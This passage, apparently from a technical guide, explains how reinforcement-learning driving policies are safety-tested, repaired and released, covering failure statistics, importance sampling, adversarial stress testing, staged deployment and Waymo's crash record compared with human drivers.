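Defenders of filters can reply that any guarantee needs assumptions. Yun and colleagues argue that it is generally impossible to give a formal guarantee for a policy without prior knowledge of how the vehicle moves. A filter's assumptions are a few numbers that engineers can measure, whereas nobody can inspect a large neural network and determine how well the car will brake. Engineers can also choose cautious numbers. A filter that always assumes braking of 4 m/s² would have stopped the car on the wet road. Alternatively,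 the car could slow to 12.6 m/s in the rain, a speed from which it can stop in 26.25 metres even with the weaker braking.

A filter can allow for errors in the physics model, but only up to a point. On ice, where braking might be only 1 m/s², the car would need 120 metres to stop from 15 m/s. A filter that always allowed for ice would make the car useless in traffic, so the developer has to give the car a way to detect ice or keep it off the road when there might be ice.

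The reply is much weaker for perception. An engineer can allow for error in a braking distance by adding a margin, but a margin doesn't help if the sensors haven't detected a pedestrian. Giving the filter its own sensors helps if they fail under different conditions from the policy's. A filter can also treat any space hidden from its sensors as occupied and slow the car enough to stop within the visible distance, but it still has to identify which spaces are hidden.

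A filter is therefore worth having, but the developer should keep checking its assumptions while the vehicle is in use. The simplest check is to compare the vehicle's predicted and actual motion and slow down if they differ. This works less well for braking, because a gentle stop at 2 m/s² looks the same on a wet road as on a dry one, so the comparison may not reveal poor grip until the car brakes hard. The filter should therefore assume poor grip whenever it is raining or close to freezing, even if the last few stops went normally.

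## Testing for failures too rare to meet by chance

Once a policy and its safety filter work together, the developer has to find out how often the combination fails. Driving a long distance and counting the crashes works for a poor policy, but a good one crashes so rarely that even a long test may not include a crash.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives, to a close approximation,

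p = 3/n

A car that has driven 10,000 km without a crash may still crash as often as once every 3,300 km. That rate is the 95% upper bound, because a car with any higher crash rate would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a crash.

The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles of driving. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

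Even this is optimistic, because cars exactly as safe as human drivers would cause an average of three deaths over that distance and so have only a 5% chance of passing. Cars twice as safe would pass 22% of the time. If deaths occur, the company has to estimate the death rate instead, and estimating it to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

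The overall crash rate is much easier to measure than the death rate. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without one would be enough. But a low crash rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, since crashes differ in severity.

The overall rate can also hide who bears the risk. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Phil, 2025), a post on a system-safety mailing list, gives risk transfer as one reason why safety involves more than statistical failure rates. A car that halved deaths among its passengers but doubled them among cyclists could still have a low overall death rate.

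### Why an update resets the count

The formula assumes that all n trials test the same policy. Suppose an old version has a proven death rate of at most one per 100 million miles, and an update changes the car's behaviour in only 0.1% of those miles. If the new behaviour causes one death per 10,000 affected miles, it adds one death per 10 million miles overall. The new version's death rate is then about ten times the old limit.

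Retraining a driving policy on its failures can make it unsafe in scenarios it used to handle safely. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, used RL to retrain a policy on scenarios in which it had hit something or left the road, then tested it on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. The retrained policy was safe in only 871 of the 1,464 scenarios in which the original had been safe. It fixed 45.5% of the 244 in which the original had failed, but the overall share of unsafe scenarios rose from 14% to about 43%.

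Miles driven by an earlier version of the policy provide evidence about the brakes, the sensors and the kinds of situation that occur. They count towards the new policy's failure rate only if the developer can show that the two versions would have acted the same way. Replaying old recordings through the new policy can show where it would have acted differently, but not what would have happened next.

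### Importance sampling

A simulator makes each mile cheaper, but the developer still has to wait for rare events if the simulated traffic is as uneventful as real traffic. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous events more common in the test and corrects for this afterwards. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in ordinary traffic and Q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate over n runs is

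p̂ = (1/n) × sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the runs that failed

Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van in one drive in 10,000, the car hits the child in 10% of those drives, and nothing else goes wrong. The true failure rate is one in 100,000. If the simulator includes the child in half of its 1,000 runs, the car crashes about 50 times. Each crash counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, which is one in 100,000. Its standard error is about 14%. Random sampling would need more than 5 million runs to be as precise.

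The correction is exact on average for any Q that can produce every failure, but with a limited number of runs the estimate can still be far off. Suppose the car also crashes in one of every 100,000 drives without a child, for a reason nobody has thought of, which brings the true rate to two in 100,000. The test includes only 500 drives without a child, so it has a 99.5% chance of missing the second kind of crash. If it does, the estimate is half the true rate, with what looks like a small margin of error. In the other 0.5% of tests, the unexpected crash has a weight of 2 and makes the estimate about 100 times too high.

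A good Q therefore needs to make every kind of failure more common, including kinds the developer doesn't know about. Most of the methods below try to learn such a Q or something close to it.

### Searching for the likeliest crash

*Adaptive stress testing* has a more modest aim, which is to find a plausible crash without estimating how often crashes happen. It uses a second RL agent, the adversary, which controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor noise or the movements of a pedestrian:

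1. At each step, the adversary chooses a disturbance and the policy under test responds.
2. The adversary receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as a reward, so unlikely disturbances cost it more.
3. It receives a large bonus if the vehicle crashes. If the run ends without a crash, it receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the vehicle missed one.
4. Policy search improves the adversary over many runs.

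Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the adversary learns to produce the most probable sequence that ends in a crash. Suppose a pedestrian's sudden step has a probability of one in 1,000 and is enough to cause a crash. The adversary's score, apart from the bonus, is −6.9. If it also adds a brake fault with a probability of one in 100, the score falls to −11.5, so it learns to leave the fault out. Without the log-probability term, the adversary might make another car swerve into the vehicle, and the developer would learn nothing about the policy from that crash.

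The method can find a serious fault quickly, but the most likely crash may be only one of many. If 1,000 other crashes are each half as likely as the one it finds, those 1,000 account for almost all of the risk.

### Learning from weaker policies

An adversary needs some indication that it is getting closer to a crash. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, had only a record of whether each run had failed. Their solution was to learn from earlier versions of the policy, which fail more often:

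1. During training, record the starting conditions of each run, how far training had progressed, and whether the run failed.
2. Train a network on these records to predict the probability of failure, f(x), from starting conditions x.
3. To find a failure, generate many starting conditions at random and run the finished policy on the one with the highest f(x). Repeat until it fails.
4. To estimate the failure rate, generate ordinary starting conditions, run each one with a probability of √f(x), and correct for this by importance sampling.

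Step 4 runs a condition with a predicted failure probability of 1% ten times as often as one with a predicted probability of 0.01%. Because only the relative size of the predictions determines how the tests are distributed, a predictor trained on weak policies can overestimate every risk a hundredfold without changing which tests are run.

Uesato and colleagues tried this on a simulated car, which had to avoid hitting walls on randomly generated tracks, and a simulated humanoid, which had to stay standing. The table gives the number of runs needed. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five policies.

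| Task | Random testing | With failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate, car | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor found failures 198 times faster for the car and 3,100 times faster for the humanoid (median speed-ups across policies). Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, was only 14 times faster for the car and 34 times faster for the humanoid, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure. Including the time to train the predictor, finding a failure was 27 times faster for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

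The humanoid results also show that a test can find no failures in a policy that does fail. Training the humanoid policy took about 300,000 runs, and 300,000 random test runs would still have had more than a 5% chance of finding no failures. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the policy, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The predictor helped them pick a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have picked using random testing.

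The main weakness is the assumption that the finished policy fails in similar ways to its predecessors. Training may remove all the old failures and introduce a new one to which the predictor assigns a low probability. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel and using their estimate if they find several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

### Getting there in stages

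*Neural bridge sampling* requires a continuous measure of safety, such as the smallest gap to another vehicle, but does not require weaker policies. It splits one very small probability into a product of larger ones. For example, one run in ten might come within 5 metres of another vehicle, and one in ten of those within 2 metres. Five such stages reach an event with a probability of one in 100,000, and each stage needs only a moderate number of runs.

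Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), replaced the fixed distances with a smooth preference for dangerous runs. A run that fails keeps its full weight. Any other run has its weight multiplied by

e^(−β × distance from failure)

When β is 0, the sample represents ordinary conditions. The method raises β in stages and moves the sampled scenarios towards failure, partly by calculating which small changes would make them more dangerous. A neural network transforms the samples from each stage into a similar shape, which makes the ratio between successive stages easier to measure. Multiplying the ratios gives the failure probability.

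In a car-racing game, two policies had almost identical average rewards of 903 and 899. Sinha and colleagues counted a reward of 150 or less as a failure. Based on 2 million random runs, the policy with the higher average failed about 25 times per million runs and the other about 9.5 times. With at most 100,000 runs, random testing could not distinguish these failure rates, but neural bridge sampling could. Its estimates still had typical errors of roughly 35% to 50%, so they are better for comparing policies than for certifying one.

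In the synthetic test, ordinary random sampling was more efficient for failures more common than about one in 1,000. A developer should therefore use it until failures become too rare for it to find efficiently.

### Traffic trained to expose failures

All of these methods get harder to use on long drives through traffic, where many vehicles make decisions at every step. Importance weights multiply over those decisions. If each of 100 decisions has a weight of 0.9, the whole run has a weight of about 0.00003, so small changes to each vehicle's behaviour can make the estimate useless.

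In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues changed as few of the simulated drivers' decisions as possible. Most simulated cars followed a model of human driving fitted to recorded traffic. At selected moments, an adversary could make one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The adversary learned when to intervene, which manoeuvre to use and with what probability.

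Ordinary RL failed to train the adversary because almost nothing in normal traffic affects the chance of a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore removed every moment when a crash could not happen within about a second, then joined the remaining moments. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the recorded steps. An adversary that received 20 points for every crash learned to cause crashes when trained on the reduced data, but learned nothing when trained on the full data.

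A high crash rate is not enough for a good estimate, so the final adversary had a different reward:

reward = −(weight under the adversary being trained) × (weight under the one collecting the data) if the car crashes, and 0 otherwise

A crash with a huge weight makes the estimate erratic, so the adversary learns to avoid such crashes. Feng and colleagues also kept the data-collecting adversary fixed. When they used the latest adversary to collect its own training data, the crash rate in the test rose sharply, but the resulting estimate was too low.

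The basic test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. In ordinary simulated traffic, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives, or about 76 million km. With the trained traffic, it took an average of 91,000 drives, about 2,100 times fewer. The same trained traffic, without retraining, also sped up testing of a second driving policy about a thousandfold. At a simulated roundabout, the number of tests fell from 8.9 million to 3,760.

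Feng and colleagues then tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a 4 km highway track and an urban track. The SUMO simulator supplied virtual traffic, so the car's real steering and brakes could respond to a dangerous cut-in without a real collision. Across all their simulated and track tests, they report that their method sped up evaluation by 1,000 to 100,000 times. SUMO models how traffic moves but not what a camera would record, so the tests are better evidence about planning and control than about perception.

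### Repairing a failure

After finding a failure, the developer can add it to the training data and retrain the whole policy, or change the policy only where it goes wrong. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (2021), compared these options on four simulated control tasks:

1. A Gaussian process predicts how close the policy will come to breaking a safety rule under untested conditions, such as a heavier cart or a different starting speed.
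2. The software tests the policy where it expects the largest improvement on the worst result so far. It then removes the conditions already explored, so that the search can find a different failure.
3. For each failure, the software finds the first state in which the policy's action breaks the rule. A temporary policy starts just before that point and learns to get past it safely.
4. A limited PPO update makes the original policy more likely to choose the temporary policy's actions in those states.

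The table shows how many failures each policy had in a search of 200 runs. The first column of results is an average over 20 searches.

| Task | Original policy | Trained only on failures | Trained on original data and failures | Corrected locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 174 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 80 | 102 | 0 | 89 |
| Two-legged walking | 41 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
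| Landing a spacecraft | 41 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

Training only on failures made the walker much worse, because it lost the ability to handle conditions in which it had been safe. Including the original data worked better but took more training. Local correction removed all the failures in three tasks. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta state that no failures remained in any task, which contradicts their figure of 89 for the pendulum.

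The correction still changes a network whose parameters affect every state, so it can alter behaviour elsewhere. Guan and Li's newer method, recoverability policy editing, leaves the original network untouched and adds a second one:

edited action = π(s) + g(s) × δ(s)

π is the original policy, δ is a learned correction, and g is a gate that is either 0 or 1. The method sorts states into three groups. In the *feasible set*, the original policy would stay safe indefinitely, so the gate stays closed. In the *recoverable set*, the original policy would eventually fail, but some sequence of corrections leads safely back to the feasible set, so the gate opens. In all other states, no correction can bring the vehicle back.

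To estimate the first set, Guan and Li ran the original policy in simulation. They labelled every state in a safe run as 1 and every state leading up to a failure as 0, and trained a network F to predict the label. They trained a second network, G, to predict how quickly the edited policy could return to the feasible set, and used PPO to train the correction to increase G. In service, the gate opens when F falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, then closes when F exceeds 0.9. The gap between the two thresholds for F keeps the gate from rapidly opening and closing.

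In one scenario, the original policy braked for a red light and collided with a car coming from the side. The edited policy sped up in three short bursts and passed with 0.53 metres to spare. Removing either of the first two bursts caused a crash. The repair worked, but a developer should examine behaviour such as speeding up towards a red light before accepting it.

| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios still safe | Total unsafe, of 1,708 |
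|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 1,464 of 1,464 | 244 |
| Retrained by RL | 111 of 244 | 871 of 1,464 | 726 |
| Edited | 117 of 244 | 1,451 of 1,464 | 140 |

The edited policy is clearly better than the retrained one, though the comparison put retraining at a disadvantage. Guan and Li retrained the policy only on scenarios in which it had failed, the same approach that made the walker worse. Mixing in ordinary driving would probably have preserved more of the policy's original ability.

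They also prove that the edited policy stays safe after any disturbance that leaves the vehicle in the feasible or recoverable set, assuming that the vehicle's motion is predictable and both sets are known exactly. In practice, F and G are estimated from simulated runs of limited length. The gate opened in about 85 of the originally safe scenarios, where it should have stayed closed, and 13 of the safe scenarios became unsafe.

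### Checking that the repair breaks nothing else

The edit repaired 117 failures (48%) and caused new failures in 13 safe scenarios (0.9%). That ratio is favorable partly because the test set contained far more dangerous scenarios than ordinary driving does. If both percentages held everywhere, the edit would cause more failures than it repaired for any policy that originally failed in fewer than about 1.8% of scenarios. The gate would probably open less often in ordinary driving, but the developer has to measure this.

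A sensible check has several parts:

1. Rerun the scenarios that prompted the repair, along with variations on them. One of Uesato and colleagues' humanoid policies had learned to handle every starting position that had made it fall in training, yet it still fell from others.
2. Run the old and new policies on the same large set of ordinary scenarios, none of them used for the repair. Count the failures that appear as well as those that disappear.
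3. Find where the two policies act differently and test those situations more heavily. This is easy with a gate, because the old and new policies are identical whenever it stays closed.
4. Search for failures in the new policy from scratch. An adversary trained against the old one may keep looking where the failures used to be.
5. Compare speed, comfort and obedience to traffic rules.

The 3/n rule also applies to the second step. Even if none of the 1,464 previously safe scenarios had become unsafe, the upper bound on the rate of new failures would have been 0.2%.

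*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (Liu, 2026) proposes making such checks routine. Its system uses a *digital twin*, a simulation that engineers keep matched to data from real vehicles and roads, to turn each collision or near miss into a reusable test. The system ranks scenarios by a weighted score for time to collision, distance, lane departure, jerkiness and collision risk, and reruns the riskiest first. This is a good way to keep old failures from returning unnoticed. However, none of Liu's seven evaluation measures tests whether failures in the twin predict failures on the road, and Liu acknowledges that the method's usefulness depends on the twin's accuracy.

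### When the search finds nothing

A directed search that finds no failures does not justify a bound of 3/n on the failure rate, because its runs are not random samples of ordinary driving. The search may have missed the conditions that cause failures. Random or properly weighted runs do give a statistical bound, but it applies only to the simulated world they were run in.

Even a mathematical proof covers only the conditions it assumes. Sinha and colleagues tested a neural network that drove a simulated car up a hill. Other researchers had proved that the network would succeed from every starting position in a certain range if the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, the network missed its target in 16 of every million runs.

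The estimated failure rate also depends on the simulator's assumed frequency of dangerous events. If the child in the earlier example is assumed to step out once in 10,000 drives but actually does so once in 5,000, the true crash rate is twice the estimate. More simulated runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. The problem is serious for rare events because recorded traffic contains few examples from which to estimate their frequency.

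Near misses happen often enough on real roads to be counted, so developers can use them to partly check a simulator's crash rate. Feng and colleagues' method also estimates how often the car will come within a given distance of another vehicle or a given time of a collision. If the simulator predicts a dangerously small gap every 500 km and the test cars record one every 100 km, the developer should not trust the simulated crash rate either. If the near-miss rates match, the simulated crash rate is more credible but could still be wrong, because the crashes that matter most may have a cause that produces no near misses beforehand, such as an object the cameras fail to detect.

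## Releasing, watching and updating the policy

No simulator contains every hazard on the road, so a policy's first real trips are also a test. Developers limit the possible damage by releasing the policy in stages, starting with one where it doesn't control the vehicle.

### From shadow mode to wider service

In *shadow mode*, the policy receives live sensor data and proposes actions while a person or an older version drives. Engineers then study where the proposed actions differed from the actual ones, especially when the driver braked and the policy would not have.

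Shadow mode adds almost no risk, but it can't show where the policy's own errors would lead. Suppose that in shadow mode a policy always chooses to steer 0.2° further to the right than the driver. The difference looks trivial because the driver keeps the car in its lane. If the policy were driving and didn't correct the error, an ordinary car would be 1.5 metres off course after 50 metres. Engineers have to let the policy drive to find out whether it would correct the error.

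| Stage | What it can reveal | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Missed detections, slow software, proposals far from what the driver did | The policy would not have braked for a person |
| Low speed with a safety driver | Errors that build up, oscillation, brakes or steering that differ from the simulator's | A takeover to prevent a collision |
| Restricted area without a safety driver | How other people react, local hazards, failures with nobody on board to correct them | A crash the vehicle helped to cause, or more near misses than predicted |
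| Wider service | Failures too rare for a small fleet, new roads and weather | A serious crash, or the same fault in several vehicles |

The developer should write down the stopping conditions in advance, because a bad result is easy to explain away after months of work. For a drone, the second stage might take place in a netted hall and the third over empty fields.

Some products stay restricted after release. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how BMW developed a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. Motorways have no crossings and normally no pedestrians or cyclists, so the system has far fewer situations to handle.

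### A simulated policy in a real van

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, took a policy through the early stages on a full-sized electric van. The policy was DriveVLM-RL, whose language-based reward came from the same research group. It had trained in CARLA on exact top-down maps of its surroundings, which a real van doesn't have, and its steering commands suited a smaller vehicle. The team replaced both the input and the output:

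1. *Input.* A network labels the pixels of the front camera image as road, vehicle, person and so on. The software then projects the labels onto flat ground to make a top-down map in the format the policy expects.
2. *Output.* The policy chooses a speed and a path curvature κ. A conventional controller converts the curvature into a steering angle, arctan(Lκ), where L is the distance between the front and rear axles.
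3. *Training.* The policy trained in CARLA for a million steps with the new output and exact maps, then for 500,000 steps with maps made from simulated camera images. Changing both at once had made training unstable.
4. *Calibration.* Measuring the van's camera, steering and response to commands took about 30 minutes. The policy's parameters stayed frozen.

For a turn with a radius of 10 metres, the simulated car needs a steering angle of 16°, but the longer van needs 20°. At 16°, the van would turn with a radius of almost 13 metres and run wide.

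The conversion cut the policy's success rate on ten test routes in CARLA from 57% to 37% with the new output alone, and to 27% with the camera-based maps as well. Of the last 30 test drives, 9 ended in a collision and 13 in a red-light violation. One likely reason is that vehicles and people on the camera-based maps overlapped their true positions by less than 1%. The converted policy did no better in the unfamiliar towns where the original had already done badly.

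Most developers would not put a policy with a 27% success rate on a road. Huang and colleagues defend doing so by arguing that the tasks they chose for the van were much simpler than the simulated routes.

Before the van moved, Huang and colleagues replayed real recordings through the policy. It requested 32 to 34 km/h on clear stretches, 0.7 km/h less when a detector found an obstacle, and 2.4 km/h less when it found a pedestrian near a stop sign. They treat this only as a check that the policy responds to hazards, since a replay can't show how it would continue to brake. Even so, slowing only from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h for a pedestrian is a good reason to be careful at the next stage.

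A separate safety layer capped the van's speed at 15 km/h and limited how quickly it could steer. It also braked if the van left a mapped area or strayed more than 0.8 metres from the lane centre, or if the camera stopped working. A safety driver could take over by turning the wheel. From 15 km/h, the van stops within 5.6 metres if the driver needs a second to react and the van brakes at 6 m/s². From 35 km/h, the highest speed the policy could request, it would need 17.6 metres.

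The team tried three tasks 20 times each, and repeated them with VLM-RL, an earlier policy whose reward used only fixed sentences.

| Task | Successes, DriveVLM-RL | Successes, VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Passing a parked obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Stopping at a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The safety driver had to intervene in 4 of DriveVLM-RL's 20 stop-sign trials and in 16 of VLM-RL's. DriveVLM-RL's reward did much better, but a policy that needs intervention in one trial in five should still go back to the simulator. All the trials took place on one day at one site in Madison, Wisconsin, and Huang and colleagues present them as a proof of concept.

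During the trials, the models that had calculated the reward in training also ran in shadow mode, scoring the live scene without affecting the van. The score stayed positive while the van followed a car, and fell when it approached an obstacle or a pedestrian. This is a useful check, because a reward model that misses dangers on real streets may also have missed them in training. But the policy drove without those models, so the falling score could not have made the van brake, although Huang and colleagues sometimes write as if it did. At most, the policy had learned to brake from similar scores in training.

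### Waymo's twelve criteria

A commercial fleet needs a more formal process. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a release:

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
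| Verification and validation | Whether every requirement has passed its tests |
| Collision avoidance | Simulated conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with people |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law in tests and in service |
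| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Scenarios likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity | Software bugs, rated by the worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and actual behaviour, and whether staff close them on time |
| Field safety | New risks that appear in service, and whether to suspend it |

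Several of these would catch faults that a collision rate misses. Measuring impeded progress, for example, would expose a policy that had learned to avoid crashes by hardly moving. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that in the collision-avoidance test, engineers run the candidate software through each simulated conflict and score collisions and serious injuries. The reference driver is a model of a sober person already watching the hazard, a tougher comparison than the average motorist. However, Waymo grades scenarios in groups, so a release may pass despite doing worse than the reference driver in some scenarios.

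Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, so outsiders can learn what Waymo examines but not how strict it is. A safety board weighs all twelve results together, without a formula. No criterion automatically overrides the others, although single events have blocked releases in the past.

The board also decides where and in what weather the new version may drive, how quickly it spreads through the fleet, and the total distance it may drive in each city. Suppose each of a fleet's 1,000 cars drives 300 km a day, and a new version has a fault that causes a crash every 100,000 km. If every car runs the new version, there are three crashes a day, so engineers who need two days to respond to the first crash can expect six more in that time. If only 50 cars run it, the first crash happens after about a week, and engineers can expect 0.3 more crashes in the next two days.

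A gradual rollout is much less useful for catching rare faults. If a fault causes one crash every 10 million km, those 50 cars would take almost two years, on average, to reveal it. The developer therefore has to keep monitoring the cars after the whole fleet has the new version. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company checks whether its cars meet the predictions on which it based its approval.

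### Updating a frozen policy

Waymo's inner loop trains the policy by RL in simulation. Its outer loop, as Waymo describes it, starts with cars in service:

1. A learned critic flags poor driving in the fleet's recordings.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives for those events and adds them to the training data.
3. The retrained driver goes through simulation, where the critic checks the fixes.
4. If the release passes the safety review, it goes to the fleet.

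Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* adds that the company uses the same kind of review for safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle models. A mistake that the critic doesn't recognize can go undetected in both step 1 and step 3, but passenger complaints, requests for remote help and crash reports may reveal it.

In this arrangement the fleet supplies data, but the developer changes the policy only between releases. Alternatively, each car could keep updating its own policy as it drives. It could then adapt to a new town within days, but it would be much harder to show that it was safe.

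If the same fleet of 1,000 cars runs one frozen policy, it drives about 110 million km a year. If none of the cars crashes, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the crash rate of one per 37 million km. If each car learns separately, there are soon 1,000 different policies with 110,000 km each, and the bound for any one of them is one crash per 37,000 km. Even that bound is too low, because a policy that changes during the year has driven much less than 110,000 km in its latest form.

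Engineers can also replay a crash through a frozen policy to look for the cause, and can go back to the previous version if an update turns out badly. A policy that learns in service may have changed since the crash. It may also forget what it doesn't practise, as the RoboRacer car did within moments of starting on a new track without its old data.

When a policy is frozen, every car running it repeats the same mistakes until the developer fixes them. A frozen policy can still respond to changing conditions if it receives them as an input. For example, given an estimate of the road's grip, it can brake earlier in the rain without changing its parameters.

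### Letting new training only help

More training data doesn't always improve a policy. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, tried to guarantee that more data never makes a policy worse. Their method, DCARL, keeps an existing driving policy as the default and learns from data the car collects while driving. A learned action replaces the default only when a worst-case estimate gives enough confidence that it will do at least as well.

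In a simplified example with made-up numbers, the default policy scores an average of 10 at a certain kind of merge. A learned alternative has averaged 12 over 4 attempts, with a standard deviation of 4. The standard error is 4/√4 = 2, so a cautious estimate, two standard errors below the average, is 8. This is below the default's 10, so the car keeps the default. If the alternative still has the same average and standard deviation after 64 attempts, the standard error is 0.5 and the cautious estimate is 11, so the car switches.

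Cao and colleagues tested DCARL in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, which they demonstrated at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. They report that it matched or beat the default policy at every stage of training. That is the right goal, but a demonstration of this size can't show whether the result holds for rare crashes.

Any guarantee of this kind rests on demanding assumptions, including that the score captures harm and that future traffic resembles the recorded traffic. Even if all 64 merging attempts went well, the crash rate could still be as high as 4.7%. If other drivers change their behaviour, the old evidence may no longer apply. The estimates must also allow for the number of comparisons. With a threshold of two standard errors, about 20 of every 1,000 alternatives that are slightly worse than the default would pass by luck.

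Someone also has to try new actions first, in a simulator or with a safety driver, to collect the evidence. A cautious developer could use DCARL's test to choose improvements for the next frozen release instead of letting each car switch policies on its own.

### The service record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of people driving the same distance in the same areas, regardless of fault.

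| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent than the benchmark, and those that injured cyclists were 86% less frequent. The smallest reduction was 48%, for front-to-rear injury crashes between vehicles, which make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

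The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, and Waymo's researchers weight it towards the districts where the cars drive most. They also raise the injury benchmark because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

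Other differences are harder to correct for. The benchmark doesn't account for the time of day, and it includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober person in a new car. The figure for serious crashes is based on only about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%.

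The total distance is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet without a death. But Waymo's table doesn't list deaths separately, and the miles come from many versions of the software. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gave a total of 220 million miles three months earlier, so the fleet now adds about 50 million miles a quarter. Even a version that stayed in every car for a whole quarter would account for less than a fifth of the total.

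Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Overall, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin they had more. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two Austin results could both be right, because they cover different years and different kinds of crash. Still, a good overall average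 doesn't guarantee a good result in every city.

### Recalls, injuries and their causes

Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports two recalls in 2026 over hazards that are rare in ordinary driving. Waymo issued one after several of its taxis drove into flooded streets. In July, Amazon's Zoox recalled more than a hundred robotaxis that could fail to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency.

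A TechCrunch investigation of US workplace-safety data, cited by Engadget, found that Waymo and Zoox vehicles injured dozens of test drivers in 2025. The injuries included sprains and whiplash, and the most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there. The data are incomplete because employers have to report only some injuries. Waymo's crash comparison would include none of these injuries because it counts only crashes, and only over miles without a human driver. Safety drivers protect the public early in a release, but developers also have to protect the drivers, for example by limiting unnecessary hard braking.

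Public records rarely show whether a fault came from reinforcement learning, from another learned part or from hand-written code. A self-driving taxi might enter a flooded street because its sensors didn't detect the water, because the policy had not learned to avoid deep water, or because a map marked the road as open. Some failures have nothing to do with software. The online publication Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

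Good results are just as hard to attribute to any one part, because Waymo's record reflects its whole system. Waymo's vice president of onboard software told Axios that purely end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into steering, could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so because its rivals are building such systems, as Axios notes in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*.

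Developers can often find the cause by replaying a recording of the incident. For the flooded street, they would insert a correct detection of the water into the recording and run the policy again. If the policy now stops, the fault was probably in perception. If it still drives on, they can check whether the reward penalized driving into water and whether training included any floods. Recall notices would be much more useful to other developers if they included the results of such tests.

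### What the rules require

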